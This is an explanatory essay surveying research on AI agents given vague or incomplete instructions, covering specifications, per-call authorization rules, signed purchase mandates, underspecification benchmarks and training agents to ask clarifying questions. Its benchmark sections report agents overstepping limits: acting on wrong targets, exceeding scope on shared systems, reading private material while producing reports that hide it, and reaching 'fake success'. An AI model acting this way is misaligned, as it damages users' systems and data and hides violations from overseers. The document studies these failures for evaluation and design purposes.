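An agent solved a problem only if its specification passed every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because much of what they wrote didn't compile. Many of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures came from specifications that were too loose, and it would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. Newer models have come out since the study appeared in May 2026, so current rates are probably higher.

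The agents could often solve a problem that they couldn't specify. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a working Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. This is a problem for using specifications to catch bad code, since the code may be right and the specification wrong.

A second model could in principle review the specification before the user sees it. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, all of which compiled, it approved 49 (26%). This test covered only one model, and a different reviewer might do better than one checking its own work. Still, a reviewer that approves a quarter of faulty specifications can't replace the user's own review.

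The benchmark is also easier than real life in one respect, because competition problems state the permitted inputs and the required output, and usually include worked examples. Agarwal and colleagues therefore mostly measured how well agents translate an intent that somebody has already written down carefully, and hardly tested how they handle requirements the user forgot to mention.

An agent has more evidence of intent when the software already exists. Specula, built by Cheng and colleagues, has agents read a program's code, documentation, bug reports and revision history, write a specification from them, and search for ways in which the program violates it. It found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced all of them in the actual code. The revision history can help distinguish bugs from deliberate choices. Databases that copy data across several servers often follow a textbook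 rule, under which a change is final only once most of the servers have saved it to permanent storage. MongoDB's developers deliberately allowed a faster, weaker setting, in which holding the change in memory is enough. Checking MongoDB against the textbook rule would have flagged this decision as a bug, but Specula found the weaker rule in the revision history. This depended on the developers having left a record of what they wanted, which the person with the shared folder may not have done.

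### Limits on what an agent may do

Most requests to an agent do not describe a function with inputs and outputs, but software can still check the agent's actions against limits. A limit can be useful without capturing the whole goal. The rule "Move files to the archive, never delete them" protects the user even if nobody has defined which files count as "old".

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should decide whether to allow an action at each tool call. Conventional systems often check only whether the caller holds a valid credential, such as a password or access token. An agent's credential may open an entire folder, so the system also has to check whether each action on a file falls within what the person delegated. Researchers have proposed written policies that software applies at each call, but the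 paper lists enforcement while the agent is running among the main remaining gaps.

For the shared folder, a model might turn the request into rules like these:

- Allow the agent to move files from "Reports" to "Archive" if nobody has edited them since 1 January 2024.
- Block all deletions.
- Block any change inside the "Finance" folder.
- Allow one email, to the team's mailing list only.

Software can enforce these rules without interpreting anything. But in each one, the model has replaced something the user meant with something software can look up. The user cares about finance reports, but the rule covers files in the finance folder, so it misses a budget that someone saved under "Board meeting". A ten-year-old report counts as new if a colleague corrected a typo in it last week. The user has to spot these problems when approving the rules, but four lines are much easier to read than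 a program.

A cautious user can accept a crude ban much more readily than a crude permission. If the ban on deletion is too strict, the agent stops and the user is irritated, but if the definition of "old" is too loose, files go missing from where people expect them.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have gone further, because they need to know who is liable when an agent buys the wrong thing. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, is now developing. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized.

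AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use mandates. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign for it. If the user is away, they sign a list of conditions beforehand, and the agent later puts together a basket and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the basket against the conditions. In both cases the agent drafts the mandate, but a screen with no language model behind it shows it to the user and collects their approval. The checks must also run in conventional code.

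AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Version 0.2 defines a fixed set of conditions, and the request fits them unevenly:

| Part of the request | Matching condition | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | Quantity | The basket holds exactly two |
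| This concert | List of acceptable item IDs | Each ticket's ID is on the list |
| No more than $1,000 | Amount range | The total is within the range, in the right currency |
| As soon as they go on sale | Execution date | The payment falls between two dates, though not that the agent was quick |
| Close to the main stage | None | Nothing, unless the agent has turned it into a list of particular ticket IDs |

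Each item in a mandate has an ID and a title, and the check compares only the IDs. In one sample mandate, the title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and only the ID shows that the shoe is a women's size 9. A user who read the title and signed could authorize the wrong size, and every check would pass. The numbers also depend on a shared understanding of their units. The documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars.

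In Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification for similar credentials, software enforces the amount, the payee and the merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are "descriptive fields" that only provide context. One of its examples is a request for a racket and some balls under $300 from a named shop. Software can check the shop and the total, but not whether the racket suits the player.

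Mandates are good at limiting damage. The AP2 documents assume that nobody can reliably prevent outsiders from manipulating an agent, so they treat the agent as a possible attacker. A manipulated agent might buy terrible seats, but a correct check will stop it from spending $1,200 on them. The checking software must reject a purchase if it finds a condition it doesn't recognise. A merchant who is unsure what the user wants can also require the user to come back and confirm.

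Signed mandates are less good at preventing misunderstandings, although AP2's documentation presents them as the answer to that problem too. The agent drafts the mandate after it has worked out what the user wants, and the specification treats how it does this as "outside of the scope". The signature proves that the user approved what was on the screen, but not that they noticed the missing line about the stage. Mastercard calls translating delegated intent into enforceable constraints "the decisive challenge", which seems right.

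Conditions can also go out of date between signing and purchase. An individual's draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, points out that Mastercard's conditions cover what the agent may buy and how it may pay, but not the state of the world when it acts. If the concert moves from Saturday to Tuesday, the ticket's ID and price may still match the conditions. AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which at least limits how long an outdated one can do harm.

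### Goals that resist a formal statement

Formalization works best for code, payments and file access, where objects have names or IDs and software can check an action before it takes effect. In code, TiCoder's short tests help because users can often recognise a right answer even when they can't write the rule behind it. Payments and file access suit formalization because much of what users care about is a limit, such as a spending cap, which software can enforce without a definition of a good seat.

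The agent could turn "close to the main stage" into "rows 1 to 10", which software could check. But it would then have to refuse row 11 at half the price, which the user might have been delighted with, and it could accept a seat in row 10 behind a pillar. The condition is now precise, but it no longer matches what the user wanted. A precise rule for "anything still useful" in the shared folder would have the same problem. For "tell the team", software can confirm that the email went to the right people, but not that it mentions the one report a colleague has been looking for.

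Changes to existing software are hard to specify for another reason. Lahiri lists them as an open problem because a request like "fix this bug" also depends on everything that should stay as it is, most of which nobody has written down. A request to clear things out also depends on unwritten assumptions about what should stay.

A sensible compromise is to write software-enforced rules for the few limits that have a clear yes or no, and to leave the rest of the request in words. The user then depends on the agent's judgment for the seats, the useful files and the email, but not for the spending cap or the ban on deletion. Drafting the rules may also help the user notice something they hadn't thought to say. For example, seeing an empty box marked "exceptions" might remind them about the auditors.

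## Experiments that remove information from the instruction

Most people will never write a specification, so agents have to handle short requests that leave out details. To measure how well they do this, researchers take a task that agents can usually complete, remove part of the instruction or make it vaguer, and run the agent again. They keep the files, tools and correct result the same, so if the agent fails more often, the change in wording is the likely cause.

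An experimenter might give two agents copies of the same shared folder, telling one "Archive every report last edited before 1 January 2024, except the finance ones" and the other "Clear out the old reports". The experimenter would then check both copies against the same list of files. A real user's complaint rarely allows this comparison, because nobody knows what the agent would have done with a better instruction.

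### What one missing detail costs

Pu and colleagues built their benchmark, LHAW, from three existing sets of tasks: office work in a simulated software company, repairs to real software, and MCP-Atlas, where the agent has to pick the right tools from many outside services. They turned clear instructions into underspecified ones in three stages:

1. A language model picks out details in the instruction, such as a file name or a threshold. It scores each one for how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right value (guessability).
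2. The model rewrites the instruction without one or two of these details, favouring those with a high value of criticality × (1 − guessability).
3. An agent attempts each rewritten task several times, and the researchers classify the task by the results.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An output file name that nobody could guess gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file that the agent could find by listing the folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so it is less likely to be removed.

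Pu and colleagues call an omission "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed but they don't all end the same way, and "benign" if all runs reach the same successful result. They discard rewritten instructions that have become a sensible but different task, like the request for all users with the ages removed. Running the tasks is a better way to find out which omissions matter than reading the instructions, because an agent can sometimes recover a missing file name by looking for it.

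The finished benchmark has 285 of these variants, 100 of them from MCP-Atlas. The table gives the MCP-Atlas results as pass@3, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds. In the columns marked "can ask", the agent had a tool for asking questions of a simulated user that had the complete instruction.

| Model | Full instruction | One detail missing | One missing, can ask | Two details missing | Two missing, can ask |
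|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Removing a single detail from the instruction lowered every model's score by about 40 points or more. Some of that drop may be luck, because a model that passed a task only once might fail it on another try even with the same instruction. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each passed at least once in three tries, which is why those three start at 100%. But they didn't use Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to choose the tasks, and those models' scores fell by similar amounts, so luck probably explains only a small part of the drop.

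When the models could ask questions, four of the five did better with two details missing from the instruction than with one. Each MCP-Atlas variant comes from a different task, so this result may reflect differences between the tasks and doesn't show that two missing details are easier to notice than one.

The averages also depend heavily on the mix of variants. Pu and colleagues chose to make half of the MCP-Atlas variants outcome-critical, 30% divergent and 20% benign. Opus 4.5 passed 14% of the outcome-critical ones and 90% of the benign ones, so a different mix would have given a very different average. The figures can't tell anyone how much a typical sloppy instruction costs. They do show that agents seldom recover certain details by themselves and often recover them by asking. With the question tool, Opus 4.5 passed 70% of the outcome-critical variants. (That gain isn't due to the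 tool alone, because the prompt that introduced it also warned the agent that the task might be missing critical information.)

The office tasks give weaker evidence. Even with the full instruction, the five models' pass@3 was only 45% to 63% on the tasks behind the 40 outcome-critical office variants, so some of the failures on those variants were not caused by the missing words.

### Once in three tries

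Pass@3 is useful to researchers who want to know whether an agent can do a task at all, but it can overstate how reliable the agent is for a user, who gets only one try at a task like clearing out a folder. An agent that succeeds every time on half the tasks and never on the rest has a pass@3 of 50%. An agent that succeeds once in three tries on that half also has a pass@3 of 50%, but a single run works only 17% of the time.

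In *AM-Bench*, agents given full instructions succeeded at least once in three runs on 85.0% of tasks and all three times on 67.0%. When the researchers removed background information, these shares fell to 34.3% and 7.2%, so the agents could still do some of the tasks but did very few reliably.

### The wrong branch, or too much of the right one

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measures whether agents cause damage, rather than just whether they fail a task. A failure may be harmless, as when the agent produces nothing or colours a spreadsheet the wrong shade of blue. The benchmark's 69 tasks come from the routine work of building and running software, such as rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documentation of a real tool. They cite the deletion of PocketOS's production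 database as an example of the possible damage.

They then varied the wording of each instruction along three axes:

- **Intent clarity**, with four levels: how plainly the instruction states the action.
- **Target certainty**, with four levels: how precisely it identifies the object, from a full name down to something like "the old one", which fits several.
- **Blast radius**, with two levels: whether it places the action somewhere contained or on a shared system where a mistake would spread.

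That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The axes correspond to the information a standard access control model requires before allowing an action: what the action is, what it acts on and where.

One of the tasks is to delete stale branches, which are old, separate lines of work inside a software project. Suppose the user wants to delete an abandoned branch called "login-test". An agent that deletes "payments-test" instead has hit the wrong target. An agent that deletes "login-test" with a forced command, overriding the check for unmerged work, has the right target but has exceeded its scope. An agent that deletes every branch that looks old has made both mistakes. A program scores each run by comparing the project before and after with a list of what the agent was supposed to change, so the scoring doesn't depend on another model's output.

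The best-known result needs some care. The researchers report that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Their abstract gives this as a share of runs, but their introduction gives it as a share of runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results settle the matter:

| Harness and model | Runs in which the agent acted | Crossed a boundary, of all runs | Crossed a boundary, of runs that acted |
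|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27.0% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 32.2% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 32.6% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 46.3% | 56% |

The higher range covers only runs in which the agent acted. The agent crossed a boundary in between 27.0% and 46.3% of all runs. In most of the runs in which it didn't act, it asked a question or stopped at a plan or dry run.

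Which agent looks worst depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all runs or only of the runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 was among the least likely to go wrong when it acted, but it acted so often that it did the most damage overall. It also had the most fully correct runs, at 36.8%. The share of all runs is more useful to someone who hands an agent fifty jobs a day, while the share of runs with action is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a finished change.

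Both figures depend on the mix of prompts, since only one version in 32 is fully explicit, so the trend along each axis is more informative. When the instruction gave the target's full name, 9.6% of the runs that acted did so on a wrong target, and 67.9% were fully correct, meaning they did the right thing and nothing more. With the vaguest description of the target, 75.1% acted on a wrong one and 8.6% were fully correct. Vague wording about the action did less harm, lowering the share of fully correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%.

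Blast radius made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained setting and 64.0% when it described a shared one, and their accuracy was about the same in both. This is the most worrying result in the study, because an agent that weighed the harm a mistake could do, as in the archiving example, would require much more confidence before changing something that everyone uses. These agents detected vague wording at least some of the time but hardly reacted to the potential harm. The test was fairly weak because it compared only two levels of blast radius, which differed only in wording. Two of the three models were also small, cheap versions, so larger models may do better.

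How often agents exceeded their scope depended heavily on what they were changing, however. On work such as tidying branches or build files, they did so in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the task type. The share rose to 60% for tasks that direct traffic to live services and 77% for those that manage infrastructure and monitoring. The researchers attribute this to shared controls. Silencing one alert may mean editing a rule that covers a dozen others, whereas deleting a file affects only that file. Similarly, an office agent asked to let one colleague into a shared folder might change the access settings for everyone.

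### Finishing the job and breaking the rules

*AM-Bench* scores completion and compliance separately. Completion means the agent produced the required result and carried out the required steps. Compliance means it kept to the limits on what it could open or change. A run succeeds only if the agent meets both criteria.

The researchers adapted 48 tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One was complete, and in each of the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Here "context" includes which files to use, and "constraint" mainly means rules about access and permission, so the categories don't exactly match those of Pu and colleagues. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. The researchers measured resource use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

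| Version of the instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
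| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 points, averaged across the ambiguous and missing versions. This reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to. One full instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with the goal missing contains the file's location and some things the agent must not do, but no request, so an agent could complete the task only by a lucky guess. The sensible response is to ask what the user wants, but no one answered questions in this experiment, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as incomplete.

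Gaps in the context also lowered completion and added about 66,600 tokens per run. The researchers think the agents probably spent many of these tokens finding and comparing possible sources. This fits the logs for one pairing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, where the agent consulted irrelevant sources in 75% of the runs checked when the context was ambiguous, compared with 1% when the instruction was complete. If a user writes "the latest figures" instead of a file name, the agent may still get the right answer but use more tokens searching for the file.

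Gaps in the constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73 points. When the constraints were missing, the agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but none of the 2,880 runs finished a task within the limits.

The prompts don't support reading this as evidence that agents disregard rules. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The full instruction bans it from opening protected profiles, and the descriptions of the relevant tools warn that these tools expose private information and aren't needed. The version without the constraint drops the ban and the warnings, and adds a sentence telling the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that then opens the profile is following its instructions, but the scoring still counts a violation because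 it uses the limits in the full version.

The 4.7% is therefore weak evidence of whether agents obey rules they know about. The 98.7% is better evidence because it comes from runs in which the agent had been given the limits, and it is reassuring, at least for tasks where nothing pushed the agent to break them. The gap between the two figures shows how much the agents' good behaviour depended on someone writing the limits down. Of the four ways to lose the finance reports, this is the one where the user never said to keep them, so the agent isn't much to blame for the loss.

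The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test. For the same meeting, the agent is told not to retrieve anything "clearly credential-bearing or secret", while a tool's description presents the private material as something used to complete the submission. Across all the tasks, the agent finished the job but broke a limit in 38.6% of runs with ambiguous constraints. The violation often doesn't show in the finished work. In a task about website logs, DeepSeek-v4-Pro wrote byte-for-byte identical reports whether or not it had read private material, so anyone checking only the report would have passed every run.

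### What an answer might have saved

The researchers did estimate what would have happened if someone had answered the agents' questions. They left runs without a question as they were. When an agent had asked something, they replaced its result with the average for the same model, harness and task under the full instruction:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the share of the three matching full-instruction runs that succeeded. Suppose an agent asks what to do with the line-count file, gets no reply and fails. If it succeeded in two of its three runs with the full instruction, the failed run now counts as 0.67.

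On this estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, from 19.4% to 29.1% when context is missing, and only from 0.0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing.

Agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing but in only 4.9% when the constraints were, even though an answer would have been just as useful to many of the agents with missing constraints. That makes sense, because an agent can't start without a goal but can proceed without knowing about a limit. Users can therefore expect some help in noticing a missing goal but very little in noticing a missing prohibition.

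The estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the user's answer would restore everything missing from the instruction and leaves out any limit the agent broke before asking. But it covers only the questions these agents chose to ask, so they could gain more by asking more, for instance after training.

### Is it worse to be vague or to say nothing?

In *AM-Bench*, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. Pu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a side experiment on their office tasks, where they hid the same details in different ways and tested one agent, Gemini 3 Flash. Its pass@3 was 29.6% when they deleted the details, 27.5% when they replaced them with a generic phrase, and 19.2% when they replaced them with a vague one.

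The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. Pu and colleagues used pass@3, while the main AM-Bench figures are averages over single runs. But AM-Bench's pass@3 scores are also lower for missing goals (23.8%) than for ambiguous ones (39.7%).

The two studies mean different things by vague wording. One of the office tasks asks the agent to colour some cells sky blue, with the exact code #87CEEB. The deleted version asks only for a change of colour, and the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue". Both omit the code, so Pu and colleagues were mostly comparing two ways of withholding the same information. In AM-Bench, an ambiguous instruction usually keeps more of the original than the missing version does. For example, "Pick a suitable summary" of a file still tells the agent to summarise it, while the missing version contains no request. It isn't surprising that the missing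 versions did more harm, since they usually leave out more information.

Two features of AM-Bench exaggerate the difference. The missing-constraint prompts can suggest that the agent use the forbidden material, so their 0.0% doesn't measure the effect of omission alone. Agents also asked questions more often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but the scoring gave them no credit for asking. After the adjustment for questions, agents score 36.6% with missing goals and 31.6% with ambiguous ones. They still score about five points lower with missing context than with ambiguous context.

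Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to confidently assume the wrong thing, while deleting the detail entirely may let it recognise that something is missing and ask. The adjusted figures for goals fit that idea. Their side experiment can't confirm it, because they didn't report how well the agent did on each kind of wording with and without questions. The experiment also used only one agent and 13 underlying tasks, so a few unusual tasks could account for much of the difference.

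Studies of simpler programming tasks, in which a model writes a single function and cannot ask questions, suggest that there is no general ranking of how much harm different flaws in an instruction do. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote each task in four ways. One version left out a necessary detail, and the others each introduced a different kind of ambiguity. The missing detail did the most harm to five of the six models on one set of 164 tasks, but phrases with two meanings did the most harm to all six on another set of 976, although people had not checked each of those rewrites.

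*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal. On one standard set of problems, ambiguous descriptions hurt all seven models more than incomplete ones did. On another, incomplete descriptions hurt six of the seven more, mostly by a point or two. Both studies used models that are now old, such as GPT-4, so the sizes of the drops are out of date. But for the same models, the more harmful flaw changed from task to task, which suggests that the task matters more than whether the description is ambiguous or incomplete.

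The request about the shared folder shows why. Without "old", it becomes "Clear out the reports in the shared folder", a clear instruction that would empty the folder, so the vague word is much safer than none. If "in the shared folder" is removed instead, an agent that can see five folders has an obvious reason to ask which one. The vague phrase "in the usual folder" might be worse than naming no folder, because the agent could pick one and start deleting. The effect seems to depend on whether the remaining words still look like a complete request and whether the agent can find the missing detail elsewhere.

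### Artificial gaps and real requests

In all of these experiments, the researchers or models they used chose which details to remove. Pu and colleagues deliberately looked for details that were important and hard to guess. Real users also leave out many details that any agent could work out. They may omit important details less often because they know they matter, or more often if the details are so familiar that they no longer notice them. Experiments of this kind can't show which is true, because they choose what is missing instead of observing what users omit.

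Many of the agents also had more freedom than a careful user would allow. The UnderSpecBench agents ran without asking for confirmation of any action, and in AM-Bench the researchers bypassed the approval steps in the Codex harness. A person who had to approve each deletion would catch some of these mistakes, but it is uncertain how many. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* cites an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. That is surely partly because most requests are fine, but someone who has approved many in a row may not read the next one closely.

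Models released since these tests will probably recover more of the missing details, but better performance on clear instructions doesn't guarantee it. In *AM-Bench*, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success with full instructions and the lowest, on average, when details were missing. They also had the lowest success when the missing detail was context, which an agent might have found by looking. Some of this could come from the harnesses, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 24.3% of the underspecified runs in one harness and 6.9% in another.

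Finally, each of these experiments began with a complete instruction and hid part of it, so somebody always knew the right answer. The sky-blue code existed all along, and a simulated user could supply it on request. This closely resembles the case of a user who forgot to mention the finance reports, but not that of a user who has never decided which reports count as old.

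## Experiments on asking the user

Agents in the LHAW experiments regained much of their lost success by asking questions. But each question interrupts the user. An agent that asked about every gap in the request to clear out the shared folder might ask a dozen questions before moving a file, so it needs a way to tell which ones are worth an interruption.

### What an answer is worth

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* points out that statisticians and decision theorists worked on the problem of when to ask in the 1950s and 1960s. They defined the value of a question as the expected loss from the best action without the answer, minus the expected loss from the best action with it. The agent should ask when that value exceeds the burden of interrupting the user.

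In the earlier example, the agent thought it 47% likely that the user wanted the reports archived. A perfect answer from the user was worth only 2.6, because archiving would do little harm even if the user wanted something else.

Now suppose there is no archive, so the agent can only delete the reports or do nothing. Doing nothing carries a loss of 20 because the folder stays full and the user has to come back to it. Deleting still has an expected loss of 47.4, so without asking, the agent does best to leave the folder alone. If it asks, it can delete the reports when the user wants that and incur the loss of 20 only in the other 47% of cases. The answer therefore reduces the expected loss by 10.5, from 20 to 9.5.

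| What the agent can do | Best action without an answer | Expected cost with an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive or delete | Archive, at a cost of 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Delete or do nothing | Do nothing, at a cost of 20 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

If an interruption carries a penalty of 5, the agent should ask only when it has no archive. A reversible option reduces the need to ask because a wrong guess does little harm.

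Cheap corrections have a similar effect. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR that compares asking with acting and being corrected. A language model lists guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates the user's likely reply to a question, and the user's likely correction if the agent acts first, and chooses whichever leads to the better result after costs. On household tasks it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56% to 59%, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, with about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often worked out that asking first gained nothing. (That wouldn't apply to a deletion, where the correction comes too late.)

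The rule works only as well as its estimates. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the rule matched or beat hand-tuned thresholds in four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. But *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for customer-service agents, which scored slightly worse than agents that asked freely (47.4 against 49.4 out of 100) and demanded slightly more of the user's attention. A wrong estimate can also stop an agent from asking at all. If the agent with no archive mistakenly treated the folder as backed up, it would rate even a mistaken deletion as less harmful than doing nothing. It would then delete the reports whatever the user replied, so it would value the question at zero.

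### Why models tend not to ask

*Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on the problem, described how agents given vague instructions often reached "fake success", where they seemed to finish the job but had strayed far from what the user wanted.

Training is part of the cause. According to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, developers train models mainly to answer questions, using data that gives little guidance on when to ask one. Graders also tend to reward fluent wording over questions that would draw out new information, which pushes models towards safe, generic questions. Benchmarks contribute too, because an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement usually scores the same as one that asked, as Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

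Extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased.

Telling a model to ask isn't enough either, at least for a small one. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. When told to ask first and answer later, the model asked every time. When the prompt left the choice open, it asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. After the researchers fine-tuned it on example conversations that included clarifying questions, it never asked.

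### Rewarding useful questions

Several groups have used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, a formula scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The difficulty is choosing a formula that rewards useful questions without encouraging the model to ask too many.

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues developed, uses two rewards in addition to one for a correct final answer. The first concerns how to ask. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is, once with the user's reply in view and once without it:

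reward for a question = 0.3 × (log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it))

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference in natural logarithms is about 1.4 and the reward is about 0.42. In one test case, the user wants the "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers two years. The question "Could you provide more context?" receives little reward because the user just repeats the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" prompts the user to give the year.

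Under the second reward, the model gains 0.3 for asking the user about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gains nothing extra for answering one directly.

CIGAsk was much better at choosing when to ask. On 1,952 financial questions, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous ones and 26% of the clear ones. Without the second reward, it asked for clarification on only 17% of the ambiguous ones. Its answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answer, up from 0.581 after fine-tuning alone.

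Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. In a batch of 100 with that mix, CIGAsk would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous questions and 22 (26%) of the 84 clear ones, so roughly three in five of its interruptions would be needless.

Deng and colleagues tested a similar reward on agents that carry out tasks. They trained a small separate model, a clarifier, which looks at the result of each tool call and either puts a question to the user or stays silent. Its reward is the rise in the average log-probability, per token, of a written statement of the user's true goal:

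reward = average log P(true goal, after the question and reply) − average log P(true goal, before)

The clarifier received a reward of zero for asking nothing, so an unhelpful question could score lower than no question. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, to keep the clarifier from earning rewards for vague ones.

The test used simulated shop and airline customers who made vague requests. The average success rate of five agents rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, which intervened 1.2 times per task. A larger, untrained clarifier intervened 2.6 times per task and lowered the success rate slightly to 23.0%. When the researchers forced the clarifier to ask more questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, probably because the extra exchanges cluttered the agent's context.

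A gain of 3.7 points is modest, but at least one agent had little more to gain. It succeeded on 17.8% of tasks with the trained clarifier and on 18% when it had the user's full intent from the start. Its remaining failures came mostly from limited ability.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) paid more attention to what the user is able to answer. Their clarifier, CLARITI, asks all its questions before a coding agent starts to repair a piece of software. Its reward has four equally weighted parts, checked in order:

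1. **Non-redundancy:** the question doesn't ask for something the user has already written.
2. **Diversity:** it isn't a stock question that would fit any bug report.
3. **Answerability:** the answer appears in the full bug report, which serves as a stand-in for what the user knows.
4. **Relevance:** it seeks the kind of information that most affects whether repairs succeed, above all error messages.

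A set of questions that fails one check doesn't go on to the next. The order matters because a model could otherwise do well on answerability by asking for things it had already read.

| Source of questions | Repairs that succeeded | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

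CLARITI performed about as well as GPT-5, with a difference of three tasks out of 250. Its main advantage was that it asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On one task, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

Even so, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were about information that was missing from the short report but present in the full one. Without the answerability reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context. That may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the drop in success.

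### Counting missed and needless questions

Some benchmarks score an agent's questions as well as its success rate, because an agent can succeed by guessing well or by asking too many questions.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) presents AskBench, a benchmark that removes details from questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects and keeps a checklist of what is missing. It measures coverage, the share of final answers that the model gave only after resolving every item on the checklist. It also counts the conversations in which the model kept asking after it had everything it needed.

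Gemini 2.5 Pro never asked a needless question by this measure, but its coverage was only 12%. It still answered 57% of the questions correctly, so many of the missing details must have been guessable or unimportant. Zhao and colleagues trained a much smaller model with rewards for asking about items on the checklist. After training, its coverage reached 68%, it asked needless questions in 3% of conversations, and it answered 62% of the questions correctly, up from 33%.

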